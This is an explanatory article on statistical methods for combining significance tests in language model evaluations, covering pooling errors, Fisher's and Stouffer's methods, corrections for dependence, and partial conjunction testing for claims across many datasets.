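# How pooled significance claims in language model evaluation can overstate what was found

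## What a pooled significance claim says

Language models are programs that produce text in response to text. Researchers measure what they can do with evaluations, which are collections of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring each answer. Many evaluations group their items into subtasks, such as one per school subject, language or dataset. A large evaluation has thousands of items, and researchers often give a model each item several times because its answers can vary.

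Authors rarely print all of this. They pool it, merging the results from many items, prompts, runs, subtasks or models into one estimate or test. The reader may see only a single line, such as "model A outperforms model B (p < 0.01)". Some papers don't report even that much. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of the subject for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the adoption of such statistics as uneven. A pooled figure can mislead in two ways. The merged results may depend on one another, so that they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A reader may also take evidence of a difference in some part of the evaluation to mean that the difference holds throughout.

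### Two models and 400 items

In this invented example, a researcher compares two models, A and B, on four subtasks of 100 items each. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Each model answers every item ten times, and its ten answers to any given item are either all right or all wrong.

| Subtask | Model A | Model B | Difference (points) | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
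|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80% | 60% | +20 | 5.3 | 0.0002 |
| History | 71% | 69% | +2 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| Coding | 64% | 66% | −2 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| Law | 65% | 69% | −4 | 4.5 | 0.37 |
| All 400 items | 70% | 66% | +4 | 2.4 | 0.09 |

The null hypothesis is the statement being tested, here that the two models would score equally well on average. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Researchers usually set a threshold of 0.05 in advance and call a result significant if the p-value is at or below it. According to *Multiple Testing*, an introduction to the field (Hemerik, 2026), a p-value is valid only if, when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value of c or less is at most c, for every c between 0 and 1. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 therefore rejects a true null hypothesis at most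 5% of the time. If the p-value is above the threshold, researchers cannot claim anything from the test, including that the models are equal.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind its calculation, not just the null hypothesis. A very small p-value means that the data would be unusual if every assumption held, but it does not show which assumption failed. These assumptions normally include independence of the observations. A tiny pooled p-value can therefore come from a real difference between the models, or from a researcher treating related answers as independent.

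The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if the researcher repeated the study many times. For a score s that is a proportion of n independent items, the formula is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

Model A's score of 80% on 100 arithmetic items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 72% to 88%. Over many studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value if the assumptions held. As Greenland and colleagues point out, this does not give any one interval a 95% chance of containing it.

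Both models faced the same items, so the researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and analyze the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, recommends this paired comparison because models tend to find the same items hard, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty from the noise. The company's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' item scores on popular evaluations. In the invented evaluation, A alone is right on 54 items and B alone on 38. The paired standard error of the 4-point gap is 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 for an unpaired calculation. The gap is 1.67 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.09.

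### Three ways to pool

That 0.09 is one of three p-values that the same answers can yield, depending on how the researcher pools them.

The crudest method counts every response as a separate observation. Each model gave 4,000 responses, so the researcher uses n = 4,000 instead of the paired calculation's 400. The standard error drops from 2.4 points to 0.76, and the p-value from 0.09 to about 0.0000001. The evidence is the same, because nine of every ten responses only repeat the tenth. Real models vary their answers, so repeats add some information, but all the answers to one item still share that item's difficulty. Miller therefore rejects a single standard error computed over all the repeated answers.

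*When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a media study of Korean commentary on the board game Go, shows how much the choice of unit can matter in real data. It uses 6,797 sentences to compare how institutional channels and individual creators refer to AI. The p-value is below 10⁻¹⁹ when every sentence is treated as independent, 0.010 when sentences are grouped into the 172 videos they come from, and 0.373 when they are grouped by channel. The estimated effect hardly changes between the first and last analyses (an odds ratio of 0.605 against 0.657). The last p-value is rough because there are only seven channels, but the first clearly can't support a claim about kinds of channel.

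A researcher can instead average the scores across all subtasks and report a single standard error. Combining the ten answers to each item into one score gives 400 item scores, which show a difference of 4 points with an interval from −0.7 to +8.7. This method is sound if the items are independent. Items that share a reading passage or translate the same original need a clustered standard error, which treats only the groups as independent. Even a correct standard error measures only the uncertainty in the average. The 4-point average lead doesn't match the result in any of the four subtasks, since A is far ahead in arithmetic, about level in history, and slightly behind in coding and law.

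The remaining method runs a separate test on each subtask and combines the p-values. Fisher's method, the best-known formula for this, combines the four p-values in the table into a single value of 0.007. This changes the null hypothesis to what Hemerik defines as the global null, that all the separate null hypotheses are true, which is false as soon as any one of them is. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, guidance for reviewers of medical trials, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) therefore limit the conclusion to an effect in "at least one study". They add that the combined result does not show how large the effect is, and that a single study can produce it. Here the arithmetic subtask does so, since the other three p-values combine to 0.72.

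Combining p-values still has a proper use. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each reach p = 0.10. None is significant on its own, but Fisher's formula gives a combined p-value of 0.01, so it would be a mistake to read them as five failures. However, five studies with weak signals can produce a similar combined p-value to one study with a strong signal and four that found nothing, and a reader who sees only the combined value cannot tell which occurred.

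### The items on the test and the items beyond it

Averaging also doesn't settle what the 70% and the 66% estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of items the benchmark is taken to represent.

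If each model always gives the same answer to the same item, rerunning A and B on the same 400 items would again produce scores of 70% and 66%. Their benchmark accuracies therefore differ by 4 points, with no uncertainty. The difference in generalized accuracy is uncertain, because the 400 items are a sample and another sample might have favoured B. The interval from −0.7 to +8.7 points applies to this difference. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that real pairs of models can likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

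Miller's algebra shows where the two uncertainties come from when models do waver. A model has a long-run average score on each item, and each answer departs from that average at random. With n items and K answers to each, the variance of the overall score is

( variance between items + average random variance / K ) / n.

The standard error of generalized accuracy includes both terms, because a new sample would bring new items as well as new answers. For benchmark accuracy it includes only the random term, because the items are fixed. Miller considers a case in which the long-run averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the variance between items is 1/12 and the random variance is 1/6. With 400 items and ten answers to each, the standard error is about 1.6 points for generalized accuracy and 0.65 for benchmark accuracy. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent would give 0.8,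 which is about half the correct figure for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. Collecting more answers to the same items can bring the standard error of benchmark accuracy arbitrarily close to zero, but reducing that of generalized accuracy below 1.4 points requires more items.

Which quantity is appropriate depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether an update broke anything on a fixed set of checks needs benchmark accuracy. Most claims about ability concern generalized accuracy, which requires the further assumption that the benchmark's items resemble the questions the claim is about. Miller's population of possible questions is hypothetical, and benchmark authors mostly write or collect their items instead of drawing them at random from a complete list. The less the items resemble the questions the claim is about, the less reliable the interval is.

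### Four readings that need more evidence

People trained in research often read too much into significance. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including students, clinicians, researchers and statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. Readers may misread a pooled result as showing that the effect is present in every subtask, that it is large, or that it would appear on new items or in other models. A small pooled p-value does not by itself establish any of these.

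A claim about every subtask needs an estimate and an interval for each, and it is only as strong as its weakest case. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of how models interpret words whose meaning depends on the speaker's situation, applies this rule by treating the evidence at the weakest level of a condition as its evidence for a claim about all levels. "A is better at all four" fails that standard because B leads in two. A claim about one named subtask requires less, but the researcher has to allow for having looked at four. If the models were equal in all of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.05 or less would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125, and the p-value for arithmetic is well below that at 0.0002. "A is better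 at arithmetic" is therefore both narrower than the pooled claim and better supported. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study across several languages, allows a statement about a named language or model only if the overall test rejects the null hypothesis and the interval for that case also qualifies.

A small p-value does not show that an effect is large, because p-values depend on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find a difference of 3. One has a standard error of 2 and a p-value of 0.13, and the other has a standard error of 1 and a p-value of 0.003. If the models disagreed as often as they do in the invented evaluation, a half-point lead for A on 100,000 items would have a p-value of about 0.001. The evidence for a large effect is the estimate with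 its interval, in units that matter to the user. Yet in one of the surveys that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a significant result implies an important effect.

To claim that a lead would carry over to new items, a researcher needs an interval for generalized accuracy, computed over independent items or groups of items. The invented lead does not support this claim because its interval includes zero. The width of that interval depends on what counts as new. For new items from the same four subtasks, the standard error is 2.4 points. For new subtasks, the observations are the four subtask differences (+20, +2, −2 and −4), and the standard error of their average is 5.5 points. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) makes the corresponding adjustment for multilingual evaluations by resampling the languages as well as the scores within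 each language, and warns that an analysis that understates variation can make too many differences between models look significant.

The same problem arises when a claim is extended to other models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and treats the questions as a random sample but the models as fixed. That is the right choice for ranking those six models, but the conclusions apply only to them. A researcher who finds that a prompt raises the scores of three models over 10,000 items has 10,000 observations for a claim about those three models, but only three for a claim about language models in general. The wider claim needs many models, preferably from different developers, with each model counted as one observation or each family of related models as one group. The plan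 for the multilingual study rules out any general statement about model size or lineage because its models are a fixed list, not a sample.

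## How Fisher's and Stouffer's methods work, and what they assume

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods both combine a list of p-values into a single one, which tests the global null hypothesis that there is no effect in any of the tests. When a null hypothesis is true and the test statistic varies on a continuous scale, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If k tests are independent and the global null is true, their p-values behave like k random draws from that range, called uniform draws. Each method transforms the p-values, adds them up, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a total at least as extreme as the one observed.

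### Fisher's method

Ronald Fisher described his method in the 1932 edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, in a passage quoted in *The poolr Package for Combining Independent and Dependent p Values* (Viechtbauer and Cinar, 2022). He considered several "quite independent tests of significance" of which few or none are significant alone, but whose probabilities are "on the whole lower than would often have been obtained by chance". He wanted a single test that used only the product of those probabilities, not the data behind them. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, raises the same problem for sets of tables that all show a weak association, and warns that the usual solution, adding the tables together, can introduce fallacies.

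The product is not itself a p-value. Two p-values of 0.10 have a product of 0.01, but the product of two uniform draws is 0.01 or less about 5.6% of the time. Fisher took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ).

For one uniform p-value, the chance that −2 ln p exceeds some number x is the chance that p is below e^(−x/2), which is simply e^(−x/2). That is the upper tail of the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of two squared independent standard normal variables. Independent chi-squared variables add up to another chi-squared variable, and their degrees of freedom add up too. Under the global null, X² therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the chance that such a variable is at least as large as the observed X². This has an exact formula. If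 P is the product of the p-values and L = −ln P, then

combined p-value = P × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

The five p-values of 0.10 from section 1 have a product of 0.00001, so L is 11.5, the bracket comes to 1,065, and the combined p-value is 0.011.

A very different list of p-values gives nearly the same combined result. Suppose one subtask has a p-value of 0.0001 and four others have 0.5, the median when there is no effect. The combined p-value is 0.008, but without the first subtask it is 0.70. A claim that at least two of the subtasks show an effect needs a partial conjunction test, whose null hypothesis is that at most one does.

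### Stouffer's method

Stouffer's method comes from *The American Soldier: Adjustment During Army Life* (1949), a study of US troops in the Second World War by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and four co-authors. It converts each p-value into a z-score, the point on the standard normal curve with that much probability above it. A p-value of 0.5 becomes z = 0, one of 0.10 becomes 1.28, and one of 0.0001 becomes 3.72. Under the global null each z-score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances of independent variables add, so the sum of k z-scores has a variance of k and a standard deviation of √k. Dividing by √k gives a standard normal variable again:

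Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k.

The five p-values of 0.10 give Z = 6.41 / 2.24 = 2.87, and a combined p-value of 0.002.

The division by √k is easy to omit. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 detectors that flag images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Its appendix gives Stouffer's statistic as the plain sum of the z-scores but assigns it a variance of 1. The variance is k, as shown in the table of null distributions in *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (Contador and Wu, 2025). The appendix formula would give a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for the five p-values of 0.10. With 14 independent tests and no effect anywhere, it would make a one-sided test at the 5% level reject 33% of the time. The error does not affect the paper's reported experiments, which use a corrected formula with the right denominator.

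In the weighted form, each z-score counts in proportion to a weight w:

Z = (w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ) / √(w₁² + … + wₖ²).

The weights let a subtask with 2,000 items count for more than one with 50. If each weight is 1 divided by the standard error of that subtask's difference, Z equals the precision-weighted average difference divided by its standard error, so Stouffer's method gives the same result as testing that average directly. The analyst must choose the weights without looking at the p-values. According to the documentation for *combine_pvalues*, a function in the Python library SciPy, weighting can make Stouffer's method more powerful than Fisher's when studies differ in size.

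Stouffer's method also needs all the p-values to be one-sided and to test the same claim, such as "A is better than B", so that a lead for B produces a negative z-score. Two-sided p-values have no sign, so a strong result for A and a strong result for B would reinforce each other. In the invented evaluation of section 1, where A led in two subtasks and trailed in two, Fisher's method gave 0.007 from the two-sided p-values. The signed z-scores are 3.78, 0.45, −0.45 and −0.90, for which Stouffer's method gives Z = 1.44 and a two-sided p-value of 0.15. Fisher's method counts a difference in either direction, while Stouffer's larger p-value reflects the weak evidence that A is better overall.

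### The same p-values under different methods

The table adds a third list of twenty z-scores, each equal to 0.5, and the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. All the p-values are one-sided, and those in the Fisher and Stouffer columns assume that the tests are independent.

| p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
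| One of 0.0001, four of 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.0005 |
| Twenty of 0.31 (z = 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.013 | 1 |

Fisher's method gives most weight to small p-values, because the magnitude of the logarithm grows quickly as p approaches zero. Stouffer's method can find significance when results lean steadily in one direction, even if no single test shows much. Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value. *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited* shows that a rival to Fisher's method, proposed by Karl Pearson in 1934, also does better when most effects share a sign. No method is best for every problem. *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* (2024) lists ten methods and cites Allan Birnbaum's 1954 result that every combination rule is the most powerful one for some problem, provided that raising a p-value never makes the combined result more significant.

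The analyst therefore has to choose a method, and Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) observe in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* that this choice often looks arbitrary. Depending on the method, the combined p-values for the same evidence range from 0.0005 to 0.048 in the second row of the table and from 0.013 to 1 in the third. If an author tries several methods and reports the smallest p-value, that p-value is no longer valid, so the analysis plan should specify the method.

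### Scores that are only right or wrong

Both methods also assume that p-values are uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, and benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong violate this assumption. Suppose two models, A and B, disagree on five items of a small subtask. If they are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model, and the one-sided p-value is the chance that A would win at least as many of the five as it did. That p-value can only be 0.03, 0.19, 0.50, 0.81, 0.97 or 1. Under the null hypothesis, it averages 0.62 instead of 0.5, and a value of 0.05 or less occurs 3% of the time instead of 5%.

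Tests like this are conservative, meaning that they reject a true null hypothesis less often than the threshold allows. Tausk (2022), in *On the Incorrect Use of Carlisle's Method for Dichotomous Variables*, explains that small departures from uniformity build up when p-values are combined. He simulated sets of twenty exact tests on yes-or-no data, with 100 patients in each group and no real difference. The combined p-value averaged 0.72 with Fisher's method and about 0.99 with Stouffer's, but would average 0.5 if the individual p-values were uniform. Stouffer's average is so high because a single p-value of exactly 1 has a z-score of minus infinity, which makes the combined p-value 1 regardless of the other results. A two-sided exact test returns a p-value of exactly 1 whenever two models tie.

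The loss can be large. If A wins four of five disagreements in each of ten small subtasks, each p-value is 0.19, and Fisher's method combines them to 0.03. But A has won 40 of the 50 disagreements overall, and the probability of winning at least 40 by chance is about 0.00001. The combined p-value is conservative, but a reader who took 0.03 as a measure of the evidence would greatly underestimate it. The problem shrinks with a few more items per subtask because the possible p-values lie closer together, and SciPy's documentation describes it as less severe in large samples.

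A common fix is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. It lowers each p-value in the example from 0.19 to 0.11, and Fisher's method then gives 0.0014. However, a test that uses mid-p-values can reject a true null hypothesis too often. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, proved that Fisher's method with mid-p-values is still conservative when the number of tests is large enough and all have the same null distribution. They also derived an upper bound that holds for any number of independent tests, which is 0.015 for the ten subtasks. In their data from a computer network that a team of testers had attacked, Fisher's method with ordinary p-values ranked one of the attacking computers joint 8,118th out of about 18,000. With mid-p-values and the new bound, that computer ranked second.

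Contador and Wu make a finer adjustment. A discrete p-value of 0.19 represents the whole interval from 0.03 to 0.19, so they replace its term in the sum with the term's average over that interval. This corrects the mean, but they prove that the adjusted terms always vary less than continuous ones would, so a test using the usual chi-squared distribution is still too conservative. They therefore compare the sum with a distribution that has the same variance. For the ten subtasks, this gives a combined p-value of about 0.0004.

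An analyst who has one-sided p-values for "A is better" and wants to test "B is better" has to recompute each one if the data are discrete. Subtracting them from 1 works with continuous data, but with discrete data it leaves out the probability of the observed result, which makes the new p-values too small. If A wins none of five disagreements, the p-value for "A is better" is 1, so subtraction gives 0 for "B is better", where the correct value is 0.03. In one of Tausk's examples, a test reversed this way rejected a true null hypothesis about 38% of the time at very small thresholds.

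### Twenty prompts on one set of questions

Independence is the most important of the three assumptions because violating it usually makes results look too strong. If the five p-values of 0.10 came from running the same deterministic test five times, the combined p-value should still be 0.10. Fisher's method would give 0.011 and Stouffer's 0.002 because both would count one result five times.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a researcher compares two models, A and B, on one set of questions, using twenty prompt templates, which are different wordings of the instructions around each question. A leads slightly under every template, with z = 0.5 each time. The z-scores sum to 10, and dividing by √20 gives a combined z-score of 2.24 and a one-sided p-value of 0.013. But the templates share their questions, so if the sample happens to contain a larger share of questions that suit A than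 the wider population does, A gains under all twenty.

The variance of a sum of correlated variables includes a term for every pair. For k z-scores it is

k + 2 × (the sum of the correlations over all pairs),

which equals k + k(k − 1)ρ when every pair has the same correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the variance is 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.3 = 134, and the standard deviation is 11.6 instead of 4.5. The correct Z is 10 / 11.6 = 0.86, and the p-value is 0.19. The variance is 6.7 times what independence would imply, so the twenty templates carry about as much information as three independent tests.

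The same formula shows the uncorrected test's error rate. At the 5% level, the test rejects when the sum exceeds 1.645 × 4.47 = 7.36. If the models are equally good, the sum has a standard deviation of 11.6 and exceeds 7.36 about 26% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the error rate from 5% to 12%. The error rate also rises with more templates, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of templates. With 100 templates and a correlation of 0.3, it is 38%. In simulations, Ling and Rho (2021, *Stable combination tests*) also found that Stouffer's method rejects far too often under strong dependence. Negative correlations make the test too cautious, but shared questions seldom produce them.

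### Shared errors and similar effects

The correlation in this formula is between the errors of the tests. Each z-score consists of a true effect, measured in standard errors, plus a random error. Two subtasks have correlated errors when the same sampling accident affects both, for example because they share questions or reading passages. A shared grader can also correlate the errors if its judgments vary over time and it grades several subtasks during the same lenient period. A shared training run correlates the errors when the claim is about a training method, because a lucky run raises the scores on every subtask. It adds no error when the claim is about the finished model, since the run is then part of what the researcher is describing.

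Similar true effects do not violate the independence assumption. Suppose that A really is about 3 points better in each of five subtasks, and each subtask has its own independently written items. The z-scores will tend to agree because A is better in every subtask, but their random errors are still independent. A combined test should detect this kind of agreement. Similar effects also cannot change the null distribution, because every effect is zero under the global null.

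The spread of the effects matters if the claim is instead that A would also lead on new subtasks. Testing that claim requires treating the subtasks as a sample, which gives a larger standard error, as in section 1. Correcting Stouffer's method for correlated errors does not test it.

Published evidence of correlation between benchmark items does not always separate these things. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied the results of 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks. They listed which models succeeded on each item and measured how similar the lists were. They then shuffled each model's results across the items, which preserves its overall score, and found that the real lists were significantly more similar than the shuffled ones. Reweighting items to account for this similarity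 changed scores by up to 10% and rankings by up to five places.

That is good evidence that rankings depend on the mix of items, but weaker evidence that the items are dependent in the way that invalidates a combined test. The shuffling also removes any tendency of the models to fail on the same items, so independently drawn items that vary in difficulty would produce a significant result too. Ailem and colleagues attribute most of the similarity to failure points the models share, and a smaller part to similarity of meaning. To correct a combined p-value, an analyst needs the correlation between the errors of the tests being combined.

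### Corrections when the correlations are known

If twenty templates use the same questions, the correlations can be estimated from the item-level results. The analyst computes the difference between A and B on every question under each template, then correlates these differences across questions for each pair of templates. Putting the correlations into the variance formula corrects Stouffer's method. When the templates have equal standard errors, it is simpler to average each question's twenty differences and run one test on the averages, which gives the same answer.

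The statistician Morton Brown proposed a correction to Fisher's method in 1975. The mean of X² is 2k whether or not the tests are independent, but correlation raises its variance above the usual 4k. Brown's method replaces the chi-squared distribution with a scaled version that has the same mean and variance as X². If V is the variance of X², the method divides X² by c = V / (4k) and uses f = 8k² / V degrees of freedom. For five copies of one test, V is 100, so c = 5 and f = 2. The corrected statistic is 23.03 / 5 = 4.6, which gives a p-value of 0.10, the same as the single test.

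V depends on the covariance between the logarithms of each pair of p-values, which originally had to be calculated by numerical integration. Kost and McDermott published a close approximation in 2002. For one-sided tests whose statistics have correlation ρ, the covariance between two terms of X² is about 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³. The table shows how the corrections change the combined result for five one-sided p-values of 0.10.

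| Correlation between the tests | Fisher, with Brown's correction | Stouffer, with the correct variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both corrections assume that the test statistics jointly follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of items but doubtful for averages over a few dozen. Two-sided p-values need different covariances from one-sided ones. Viechtbauer and Cinar advise against using the corrected Stouffer method on two-sided p-values, because the transformed scores are no longer jointly normal. Their R package computes both corrections. SciPy's function for combining p-values doesn't include Brown's or Kost's method, so an analyst who uses it on correlated p-values gets an uncorrected result.

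Viechtbauer and Cinar also describe a looser approach, which estimates an "effective number of tests" from the correlation matrix and shrinks the statistic accordingly. They call such adjustments ad hoc and show that some of the estimators give the wrong number even when the tests fall into groups of exact copies.

### Corrections when they are not

When a paper reports only p-values, readers can't see the correlations between its tests. Joachim Hartung's 1999 method estimates a common correlation from the p-values themselves. Independent z-scores should have a variance of about 1 around their average, and correlated z-scores vary less, so the method estimates the correlation as 1 minus the observed variance. This estimate then goes into the denominator of Stouffer's formula.

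The estimate is unbiased only if the global null is true, and it is poor when computed from only a few z-scores. Five z-scores of 1.28 have zero variance, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the combined p-value is 0.10. That is correct for five copies of one test but much too cautious for five independent tests that agree. With one p-value of 0.0001 and four of 0.5, the estimate is −1.8, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1. The method suits Dadalto and colleagues better because they can average over a large set of ordinary images on which the null hypothesis holds. An evaluation with five subtasks has no comparable set to average over.

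The Cauchy combination test avoids estimating the correlation. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, developed it for genetics, where a study may combine hundreds of thousands of correlated p-values. It computes

T = w₁ tan((0.5 − p₁)π) + … + wₖ tan((0.5 − pₖ)π),

with weights that add up to 1, and the combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. Under the null hypothesis each term follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. An average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, and so does an average of identical copies. Liu and Xie proved that for correlations in between, the extreme tail is still approximately right if every pair of test statistics is jointly normal. They simulated 150 combinations of correlation structure and number of tests, and the error rates were close to the nominal ones, especially at small thresholds.

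This robustness comes with lower power. When all the p-values are equal, the test returns their common value, so agreement between weak results adds no evidence, even if the tests are independent. Five p-values of 0.10 give 0.10, and the twenty templates give 0.31. The smallest p-values dominate the sum, as they do in the closely related harmonic mean p-value. One p-value of 0.0001 among four of 0.5 gives 0.0005, the same as Bonferroni. Values near 1 are just as influential in the other direction. A p-value of 0.9999 cancels one of 0.0001, and a tie with a p-value of exactly 1 outweighs all the other results.

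*The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the tail result to weaker conditions that six common models of dependence satisfy. But *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) constructed a case without joint normality in which the test rejects a true null hypothesis too often. So "arbitrary dependence" in the titles of such papers means any strength of correlation, but not every form of dependence. Bonferroni does hold under every form, but it uses only the smallest p-value.

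### Resampling whole items

An analyst who has the item-level results can use them to account for the dependence between tests. If models A and B were interchangeable, swapping their results on any question would leave the distribution of results unchanged. So for each question, a computer swaps the two models' results under all twenty templates at once, with probability one half. It then recomputes the twenty test statistics and their combination. After 9,999 rounds, the p-value is the number of rounds with a combined result at least as extreme as the real one, plus 1, divided by 10,000. The swaps remove any systematic difference between the models but preserve the correlations between templates, whatever their form. The method also works for discrete scores, because it compares the real result with others computed from the same kind of scores.

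Yu and colleagues use a related method, the bootstrap, which simulates new versions of the shared dataset and recomputes every test on each one. They find that among methods that properly account for dependence, Stouffer's is the most powerful for normally distributed tests, ahead of the Cauchy combination. Resampling therefore lets Stouffer's method use the added evidence from agreeing results, which the Cauchy combination loses.

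In genetics the main drawback is computing time. Viechtbauer and Cinar mention analyses of 20,000 genes that can take days or weeks, because each gene may need a million or more rounds. A language model evaluation with one main comparison needs only a few thousand rounds on stored scores and no new answers from the models. Access to the scores is a bigger obstacle, since readers of a paper often don't have them.

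The resampled units must also be independent. If forty questions share four passages, the swaps must apply to whole passages. Each passage is either swapped or not, which gives only 16 arrangements, so no p-value can fall below 1/16. Resampling questions also cannot reveal errors from other sources. If one grader scored every answer or one training run produced the model, every resampled dataset shares that grader or run, and only additional graders or runs can show how much the result depends on it.

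## Comparing language systems over many datasets: the 2017 replicability analysis

Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to parse, classify and translate text, faced the pooling problem before large language models existed. By the 2010s they usually tested a new algorithm on many datasets, in different languages and kinds of text, and counted the datasets on which it was significantly better. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, showed that this count gives no protection against overclaiming. They proposed replacing the count with a lower bound on the number of datasets where one algorithm is better and a procedure for identifying those datasets.

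Earlier work had mostly dealt with one dataset at a time. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, showed that when two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5, skipping the paired comparison described in section 1 makes the standard error 41% too large. Yeh left unresolved the dependence among test items, which usually makes the standard error too small if ignored. For several datasets, researchers could use tests that Janez Demšar recommended in 2006, but Dror and colleagues describe these as checking only whether the systems differ on at least one dataset.

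### From "at least one" to "at least u"

In section 1, the chance of at least one significant result from four independent tests with no real differences was 19%. With 100 such tests, the chance is 99.4%, and on average five are significant. The number of significant datasets can therefore exceed the number with a real difference. It can also be too low, because a p-value of 0.06 adds no more to it than one of 0.9.

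Testing the global null avoids this problem but supports only the claim that at least one dataset shows an effect. The partial conjunction test, which Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed in 2008, supports stronger claims. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the N datasets show an effect, so rejecting it means that at least u do. Setting u = 1 gives the global null, and setting u = N gives a claim about every dataset.

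Even if the null hypothesis is true, up to u − 1 datasets may have real effects, possibly extremely strong ones, so their p-values can't count as evidence for one more. The test therefore drops the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the remaining N − u + 1 with any method that is valid for the global null. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, notes that this is the same as combining every subset of N − u + 1 p-values and keeping the largest combined p-value. The test therefore rejects the null only if the combined p-value is significant no matter which u − 1 datasets are removed.

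In the invented evaluation of section 1, Fisher's method gave 0.007 for all four subtasks and 0.72 without arithmetic. These are the partial conjunction p-values for "at least one" and "at least two" subtasks, respectively. The difference also matters in medicine. *Quantifying replicability in systematic reviews* (Shenhav, Heller and Benjamini, 2015) examined 21 reviews of breast cancer trials, each review with a significant pooled result. In 13 of them, removing a single trial made at least one main result non-significant.

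With the p-values in order from p₍₁₎, the smallest, to p₍N₎, the two versions that Dror and colleagues use are:

Bonferroni: (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

Fisher's combined p-value is the chance that a chi-squared variable with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom is at least −2 (ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍N₎).

Fisher's version requires independent tests (see section 2), while Bonferroni's is valid under any dependence. To count datasets, the analyst starts at u = 1 and raises u until the p-value exceeds 0.05. The last u before that happens is the lower bound on the count. Trying several values of u needs no further correction because, if the true count is k, the bound can exceed k only when the test for u = k + 1 rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time.

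### Naming the datasets

A lower bound of five doesn't identify which datasets show a real difference between the systems. To identify them, Dror and colleagues recommend a procedure that Sture Holm published in 1979. It compares the smallest of the N p-values with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The analyst names only the datasets whose p-values came before that one.

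Holm's procedure keeps the chance of naming even one wrong dataset at or below 5%, however the p-values depend on one another. Suppose m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m hypotheses remain, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m true nulls produces a p-value that small is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. Holm uses the same thresholds as the Bonferroni formula above, so the number of datasets it names always equals the Bonferroni count. The plain Bonferroni correction never names more datasets than Holm and often names fewer.

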